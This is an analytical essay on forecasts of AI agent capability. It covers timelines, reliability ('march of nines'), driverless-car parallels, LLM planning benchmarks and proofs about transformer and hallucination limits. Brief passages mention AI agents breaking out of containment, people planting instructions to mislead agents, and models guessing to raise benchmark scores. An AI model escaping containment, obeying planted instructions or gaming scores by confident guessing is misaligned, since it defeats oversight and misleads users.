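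Others who take the feedback loop seriously are less confident. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's study. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate, gave a 10% to 20% chance that the feedback loop would run that far within three years.

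### Shifting goalposts

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) thinks that many sceptics are no longer arguing in good faith. Twenty years ago, he writes, he and his colleagues said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. He says that both have now happened, and includes himself among those who were wrong. He complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people say nobody ever doubted the latest feat, then name another that would really change their minds.

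The complaint is fair when aimed at anyone who set such a test and dropped it once a model passed. It doesn't apply to people who have said all along that agents would be unreliable, since one famous proof doesn't contradict that. Aaronson calls the change "wildly unevenly distributed" and notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. Writing down the test and the date in advance, as Marcus did in his bets, keeps people from changing the test later, and optimists should do the same with their forecasts.

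### How the optimists' forecasts have fared

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. This partly came true in programming. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. General assistants did much worse. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and showed it booking a trip, but few people adopted it, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) note in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

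*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence in the course of 2027. It predicted that agents' best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software-repair benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so agents made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo, assessing their own group's scenario, put overall progress on its measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace, and raised that estimate to 75% in July 2026. The scenario also correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

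Forecasts have since erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in August that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project's figure is 1.7, which it says puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

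The table adds two forecasts by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both quoted in a discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*.

| Forecast | Made | Due | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: a model could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | Largely right |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right in programming, mostly wrong elsewhere |
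| *AI 2027*: agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Wrong, and still only 81% at the end of 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Right, at about $20 billion |
| Aschenbrenner: a drop-in remote worker | June 2024 | End of 2027 | Open, with memory and knowledge of the company still weak |
| Kokotajlo: full automation of AI research, slightly more likely than not | November 2026 | End of 2027 | Open |
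| Clark: a model trains its successor from start to finish | May 2026 | Mid-2028 | Open |
| Amodei: AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" | 2025 | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Open |
| Patel: AI matches the best experts in every field | November 2026 | 2030 | Open |

Words like "may" and "possibly" make several of these forecasts hard to prove wrong, and the deadlines for the boldest have not yet passed. Aschenbrenner's forecast most directly tests whether agents can do ordinary work. He expects that by the end of 2027 a company will be able to hire an agent, let it read the files for a few weeks, and leave it to work on a project alone.

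## The view that the obstacles can be solved, but slowly or only with a new idea

Some researchers think language models can become dependable agents, but expect this to take much longer than the optimists do. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, cites abilities that models still lack and the work needed to make any system dependable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people and organizations will need years to adapt even to very capable agents. Ege Erdil doubts that AI will speed up its own development as much as Kokotajlo expects.

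### Karpathy: a decade of agents

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said many people had called 2025 the year of agents, but he thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but he judged them by whether an employer would give one the work of an employee or an intern. Nobody did, he said, because agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He thought these problems could be solved but were difficult. His estimate of a decade was a guess, based on about fifteen years of watching other people's predictions about AI turn out wrong.

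Karpathy expects some of the problems to need new ideas. In OpenAI's early years he worked on a project called Universe, which tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started by pressing keys almost at random and rarely earned a reward. The project needed a network that already understood something about language and the world, and nobody had built one yet, so more engineering wouldn't have saved it. Karpathy suspects that today's agents also lack something. He would like a way for them to learn on the job, and a way to remove much of what a model has memorized while keeping its ability to solve problems. He thinks models rely too heavily on memory and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet.

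Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, puts more emphasis on the need for a new idea. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he said that models generalize far worse than people, and that fixing this would take research rather than larger training runs. He described asking a model to fix a bug. It fixed the bug but introduced a second one, and when he pointed out the second, it brought back the first. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

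Karpathy's opinion of coding agents soon rose. In January 2026 he wrote on X that he had gone from doing about 80% of his programming himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. This puts him closer to the optimists on programming. But his forecast was about an agent that could take over an intern's job, which involves much more than writing code under an expert programmer's supervision.

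### The cost of each nine

Karpathy calls the slow part of the work a "march of nines". A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has two. In his experience, each additional nine takes about as much work as the last.

Raising an agent's success rate from 90% to 99% means eliminating nine of every ten failures, and raising it to 99.9% means eliminating nine of every ten that remain.

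| Success rate | Failures in 10,000 tasks | Failures removed by the latest nine | Tasks needed to see about ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | – | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90 | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 9 | 100,000 |

If Karpathy is right, removing the last 9 failures takes a developer as much work as removing the first 900. Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, therefore expects in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* that more reliability will at some point cost more than it is worth. Gorman expects that people will still be checking coding agents' work at that point.

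Karpathy guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. At that pace, an agent that now succeeds at 90% of some task would need another five to seven and a half years to reach 99.99%. But the rule describes the amount of work rather than the time it takes, and more engineers, or agents that do part of the engineering, could finish the same work sooner.

Neither Karpathy nor Gorman offers data to show that each nine takes the same amount of work. The last column of the table suggests that the work could easily increase with each nine, since developers have to find a failure before they can fix it, and each nine makes failures ten times rarer. The work stays constant only if trials become much easier to run or more plentiful as the system improves. It could also fall suddenly if a new method removes many kinds of failure at once.

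### What happened with driverless cars

Karpathy takes many of his intuitions from driverless cars. A truck built at Carnegie Mellon University was driving itself on roads in 1986. In 2014 a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him on a faultless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin also said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

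By then cars had long been able to stay in a lane and stop at a red light. Most of the remaining work was on situations that are each rare but together common, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash, or a driver suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company looks for these situations. Waymo has driven tens of billions of miles in a simulation where other cars react when the driverless car brakes or swerves. Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other cars in a recording can't react. A separate AI system reviews real and simulated driving and picks out bad behaviour, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

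The company also changed its basic design. It once had a separate program for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or reading traffic lights, but found the programs impossible to maintain as their number grew. It replaced them with fewer, larger models trained on more data. So even in the standard example of slow engineering, some of the progress came from a better method.

The results are now good. By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, and the company calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage over roughly 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people,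 according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Cutting crashes by 82% is only about three-quarters of a nine, so Waymo had to do most of its work just to become as safe as an ordinary driver.

The average also hides large differences between cities. In the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The cars also still mishandle temporary traffic restrictions on freeways. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, and in June it told federal regulators that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides after making changes. On November 5 three cars entered another closure, on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day one tried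 to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused freeway rides in every city that had them, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its service on ordinary streets continued.

### How far agents resemble cars

The history of driverless cars is a good reason to distrust demonstrations. A perfect drive in 2014 showed that a car could handle one route on one day, and a video of an agent booking a trip shows little more than that it could book that trip once. The work-zone failures are also a reason not to rely on an agent's average score. Waymo had an excellent overall record, but its cars kept making the same mistake even after the company knew about the problem and had tried to fix it.

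The comparison is much weaker as a guide to how long agents will take. A coding agent can discard a failed correction, but a collision can't be undone. An agent can also be useful while it is unreliable. A programmer who reviews every change may gain a lot from an agent that is right 90% of the time, whereas a car with that record would be too dangerous to ride in. Karpathy accepts this for casual programming, but he thinks software that handles private data is more like driving, because one mistake can expose the records of millions of people.

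Testing is also easier for software. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo had covered almost exactly that distance by this summer. A developer can have an agent attempt a million software repairs in far less time. Waymo's simulations make up part of the difference, but simulated traffic only approximates real traffic, while a copy of a shop's code behaves exactly like the original. This advantage disappears when the agent's work depends on how customers or colleagues respond, because a simulated customer may be no more realistic than a simulated driver.

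Patel also objected to Karpathy that much of the decade went on teaching cars to recognize their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, and that language models already have a good deal of that ability. Bringing agents into a new kind of work might then be like bringing an existing driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced that models generalize so well. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs very little, whereas every extra robotaxi is a new car. Karpathy agreed, and said that changing bits is a million times easier than changing anything in the physical world.

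In other ways, agents face a harder problem than self-driving cars. Driving is one task with similar rules everywhere, and people know roughly what a good driver does. Office work consists of thousands of tasks, and companies often haven't written down what counts as doing them well. People also plant instructions to mislead agents, which is rarely a problem on the road. The history of self-driving cars therefore supports Karpathy's claim that dependable agents will arrive long after impressive ones, but we can't tell from it whether the gap will be three years or fifteen.

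### Kapoor and Narayanan: the pace of people and organizations

Waymo's freeway service now depends on a state agency's decision as well as on its software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be the usual pattern. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, rather than as something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

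Electricity shows why this can take so long. Factories had access to electric motors in the 1880s, but the economic historian Paul David found that most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. They benefited much more after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each placed where it was needed.

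In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument for a time of much stronger models in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think human and organizational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they ask whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by doing some of the testing on computers. They also criticize people who use existing rules and professions as a reason to change nothing.

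This is a claim about the economy, so it could be true whichever kind of obstacle agents face. Before putting even a perfectly reliable agent to work, a company would have to give it access to files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes, and change the jobs of the people around it. The drop-in remote worker that Aschenbrenner expects would partly avoid this problem, because it could take over a job as it stands, without the company reorganizing first. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strongest where the law or public safety requires a slow process, and weaker for jobs that people already do entirely on a computer.

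It is also weaker inside the AI companies, which are eager to use their own agents and need nobody's permission. If the feedback loop that Patel and Kokotajlo describe happens there, capabilities could advance quickly even while the rest of the economy adapts slowly. Kapoor and colleagues answer that agents can't yet do the research such a loop needs. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

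### Erdil: doubts about the feedback loop

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about the software-only singularity. In this scenario, the feedback loop delivers perhaps ten years of progress in six months, even though the stock of chips is fixed and the data is roughly fixed, apart from what AI generates itself. In the debate published by Patel, Erdil said the evidence was too weak to give this scenario a high probability.

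The loop is harder to sustain because the easy improvements come first. If doubling all the research effort ever spent on making AI more efficient would more than double efficiency, each round of improvement supplies enough extra research to make the next round faster. If efficiency would less than double, each round is slower than the one before and the loop dies out. Nobody has measured this well enough for AI research to know which is true.

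A limited supply of chips could also slow the loop. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2025 interview with Patel that progress in AI depends on computation for experiments as well as on clever researchers. A project might spend half its time on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI made the first half ten times faster, the project would take 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of its former time, so it would be about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double its speed. Optimists reply that better researchers would run fewer and smaller experiments, so the waiting would shrink too.

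The AI Futures Project estimates a speedup of 1.7 times at Anthropic, which fits either view. If research becomes five or ten times faster without a similar increase in chips, Erdil's doubts will look mistaken. If the speedup stays near two times while the agents keep improving, Kokotajlo's forecast will look doubtful.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040, which is slow only compared with Kokotajlo's forecast. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Both predictions are easy to check, and the first would require agents to master thousands of games that nobody had trained them on individually.

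## Whether language models can plan, and what the proofs of their limits show

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat a video game it wasn't trained on. To do that, an agent has to plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In classical planning, the simplest kind, the planner knows every relevant fact and exactly what each action does. For example, if a truck and a package are in Paris and the customer is in London, the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

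Plans get harder to find when one action undoes the result of another. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that language models can't handle such interactions on their own. Other researchers have published mathematical proofs that these models must fail at some tasks.

### Blocksworld and its disguises

Kambhampati's group often uses a puzzle called Blocksworld. Under the rules in *PlanBench* (2022), the group's benchmark, a hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The hand can put the block on the table or on another clear block.

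Suppose C is on top of A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that starts with "A on B" moves C aside and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. A planner that starts with "B on C" buries A under B and C. The right plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. The planner has to consider both parts of the goal before it makes the first move.

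The basic test has 600 puzzles, each with three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that GPT-4 solved about 35% of them. Meta's Llama 3.1, the best of the models without special training in reasoning, solved 62.6%.

The researchers then gave the puzzles' actions and objects unrelated names but kept the rules the same. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. But none of these language models reached 5%, and GPT-4 solved only one of the 600 puzzles when the prompt contained no worked example. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the names back raised its score only to 10%. Kambhampati concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans similar to those in their training text, which he calls approximate retrieval.

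OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings as names. On 110 larger puzzles, which had up to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps to solve, its score fell to about 24%. The researchers also altered 100 small puzzles to make them impossible. The model correctly identified 27 of them as impossible, but for 54 it gave a complete plan that couldn't work.

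Language models can now plan. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They gave the models no tools and used a program to check every plan. For comparison, they ran Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, for up to half an hour on each problem.

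| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Memory may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognized a familiar puzzle behind the random names in four of the eight kinds of problem, but never in the other four. In those four, it still solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary names, a result that approximate retrieval doesn't explain well.

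Results varied widely between types of puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one type, but only 16 of 45 about planning the work of planetary rovers. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of those. Any valid plan counted, however long. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues think conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there. Conventional planners also need only one processor core and often take seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialized chips.

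*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models, with up to 27 billion weights, on 1,040 questions, each about one part of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning did better on questions about a single step, such as whether an action is possible now, but improved much less on questions about whether a state can ever be reached or what has to happen in every successful plan. To answer these, a model has to rule out every alternative, while an ordinary planning problem needs only one route that works. This may also be why o1-preview so rarely noticed that a puzzle was impossible.

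A harness with files for listing visited states and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use it. But the models had some information they failed to use. When Huang and colleagues trained a simple program to read the models' internal activity, it judged proposed answers correctly 66% of the time, while the models themselves did so 50% of the time. That is a reason to suspect the training more than the architecture. The study didn't include the strongest models, so the weakness may already be smaller in them.

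Another small study bears on whether training in one environment helps in others. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, published in January 2026, describes a model with 1.7 billion weights that was trained on ten kinds of planning problem. The skill didn't carry over to new kinds, even when a plan checker supplied the reward. The model is tiny by current standards, and Gemini's results suggest that much larger ones generalize better, but the experiment shows that a perfectly accurate reward isn't enough by itself to make planning skill generalize.

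### Letting a program check the plan

Kambhampati has always seen some use for language models in planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) recommends having the model propose a plan and one or more programs check it. If a checker finds a fault, the harness puts the checker's feedback into a new prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

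The checkers have to be sound, meaning they never accept a wrong plan. The system then never returns a plan that breaks the rules it checks, however often the model makes mistakes. But it may return nothing if the model never proposes a good plan.

With this kind of feedback, older models solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles within 15 rounds but only about 10% of the disguised ones, for which they rarely had a sensible first guess. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found larger gains with a better model, o1-preview, whose score on long Blocksworld puzzles rose from about 24% to 98.2% in seven rounds. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes through a maze, its score rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, while the cost of 55 puzzles rose from $43 to $203. On planning trips through ten cities, o1-preview with feedback still scored only 15.5%.

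Having the model check its own plans worked badly at the time. In tests on graph colouring, where linked points need different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at finding them. Criticising its own answers made its results worse, because it discarded correct answers it had already found.

Coding agents use much the same method when they run a compiler and tests, though wrong programs can pass ordinary tests. The harder part is often specifying what the checker should require, as with the shop's courier schedule. For a business trip, a program can check the budget and the connections, but somebody has to add the rule that the traveller can't arrive late for a funeral.

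A conventional planner can also do the planning and leave the details to language models. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, demonstrates this with travel booking. A planner decides the order of the bookings, and a language-model agent makes each one. A monitoring program checks for results that contradict the plan, such as a flight that lands after hotel check-in closes, and requests a new plan when it finds one. The researchers treat agent errors as inevitable, so they design the system to recover from them. The demonstration doesn't measure how often the system succeeds.

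### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models have a limit that more thinking doesn't remove. They used four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was Blocksworld, and another was Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

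Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution that quickly becomes very long. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 smaller ones on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then:

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The models, which included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. The collapse began at seven or eight disks on Tower of Hanoi and at three pairs on River Crossing, although three pairs need only 11 moves. As the puzzles approached this point, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for much more. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues thought current methods might be meeting "fundamental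 barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. His first objection was that the models did not have room to write out the full solution. At about ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take roughly 330,000 tokens, about five times the models' limit of 64,000. But the models failed before reaching ten disks, which take only about 10,000 tokens. In a revised version, Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models cut their answers short even though they had room left.

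Apple's researchers have a good answer to that. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models were making mistakes well before they had any reason to stop. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still ran into trouble at around eight disks. (Small errors in carrying out a long plan could produce such a collapse without any failure to understand the puzzle.)

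Lawsen's second objection was right. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted the models as failing these puzzles. Apple's researchers removed the unsolvable puzzles and pointed out that the models had already failed at three pairs. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs up to 200 correct moves, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The larger boat lets the player repeat one simple routine, while the smaller one leaves few safe moves. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to plan a solution.

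The third objection was that an agent would write a program instead of listing every move. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they were very accurate in a few trials. This is weak evidence of planning, because textbooks contain that program and a model could recall it.

River Crossing is a better test. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. Once it could run code, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first method was wrong, but it noticed the error when it ran a simulation and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o had the same tool but gave an invalid answer because it didn't catch the flaw in its plan. These are individual cases, not success rates, but they show that a tool is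 much more useful to a model that tests its own ideas.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools hide what a model can do alone, much as software would hide whether a student can integrate by hand. That objection is fair if the question is how the network reasons, but the result with tools matters more to someone deciding whether to give an agent a job. The collapse also didn't persist in later models, even without tools. Corrêa and colleagues found that these models could write valid plans of several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729 steps.

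### What a transformer can compute

The experiments show what particular models did, but theorems about transformers can cover every possible setting of the weights, including those of models nobody has trained yet.

Complexity theorists compare a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, to a circuit in which simple gates pass signals forward through layers. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of the input length). Gates in these circuits can test whether most of their inputs are on. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ when they answer without writing intermediate steps.

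Multiplication and sorting are in TC⁰, but if the usual conjecture is right, tracking a ball under five cups through any number of swaps is not. Kambhampati's group argued informally along these lines in 2024, writing that a system that takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in a principled way.

The limit largely disappears when the model can write out intermediate steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with a polynomial number of these steps can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no bound on the number of steps, it can carry out any computation.

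Proofs of this kind have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, then looks back for the last symbol written there. A fixed number of layers can do this and look up the next rule. Conversely, an ordinary computer can simulate polynomially many steps of the transformer in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve problems outside P in that many steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result for transformers with lower numerical precision.

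The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, published in March 2026, examines whether a transformer trained to check short plans can learn to check long ones. Many standard planning puzzles have a regular structure that makes this possible, but there is no such guarantee for plans in general. An agent's context window is also finite, and even a polynomial number of steps can exceed it. If a task takes n³ steps and n is 1,000, writing out every step would take at least a billion tokens.

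Classical planning as a whole is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If another widely held conjecture is right, it is therefore harder than anything in P, and no machine or person has a fast method for every planning problem. Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 of the 360 problems in the comparison above. But the hardness of planning in general doesn't explain GPT-4's results on Blocksworld, because, as Valmeekam and colleagues point out, a computer can find out in polynomial time whether a Blocksworld puzzle has a plan.

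### The argument that agents can't do or check complex tasks

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka try to show in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) that the limited computation per token limits what agents can do. They reason that a transformer does on the order of N²d operations for an input of N tokens, where d is the number of values it uses to represent each token. If a task needs more operations than that, they argue, the model can't complete it and its answer will be wrong. By the same reasoning, one agent can't check another's work when the check needs too many operations.

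This argument relies on a theorem, proved in the 1960s, that some problems take more than N² steps whatever the method. Any machine that always stops after N² steps will therefore fail at them. But an agent doesn't stop after one token, and each further token adds more steps. The Sikkas answer that reasoning models have too small a token budget for many tasks. That is true, but every computer can run only a limited number of steps, and a developer can raise a model's token budget.

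The operation count is also a problem for one of their own examples. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications. But the matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has a length N of at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. A transformer might still get the product wrong, but the operation count doesn't prove that it must.

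An agent can also have an ordinary computer do the calculation. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications of numbers, which a laptop can do in about a second. Checking a claimed product AB = C can take even less computation. A program can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and test whether A(Br) equals Cr. For n-by-n matrices, this takes about n² steps. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so after 20 independent tests the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

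Some checks are much harder. Nobody has a method that is guaranteed to confirm quickly, for any number of towns, that a delivery route is the shortest possible. But people and ordinary software face the same limit. Specialized programs can often confirm the shortest route through hundreds of towns, and companies usually accept a good route without proof that it is the shortest. The Sikkas' argument is a good reason to distrust an agent that does a large calculation without writing out the steps or running code, but it doesn't support a general limit on what agents can do.

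### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved that no language model can avoid all hallucinations. Their argument resembles Turing's proof about programs that never finish. They list every model of a given kind, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second, and so on, which makes every model in the list wrong about something.

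The proof assumes that the correct answers can be anything a computer could calculate, including answers chosen to make the models fail. It counts any error as a hallucination and requires the model to answer every question. The proof also applies to any other program that must answer every question. It doesn't show how often errors occur, or whether any of them involve questions people ask.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a more practical result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, follow no pattern. A model that has seen a birthday once can't reliably tell it from a plausible wrong date. But pretraining rewards the model for spreading its probability over the plausible dates, so it gives one of them anyway. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that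 a model with only pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. A program that looked up the answers to a fixed list of questions and declined all others would never hallucinate. They blame the later stages of training, along with benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so that guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

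Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model the penalty. Suppose the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points, and a model that is right with probability p can expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure scores higher on average by declining.

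OpenAI's figures show that declining more questions can greatly reduce a model's wrong answers with little loss of correct ones. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. For an agent, declining often means asking the user, for example which test file to run. Asking prevents errors, but an agent that stops to ask every few minutes can't work alone for long.

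### Sorting the limits

The results above fall into all four senses of "fundamental".

| Result | Kind of limit | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| No fast method solves every planning problem | Computation, if the usual conjecture holds | Fast plans for many particular problems |
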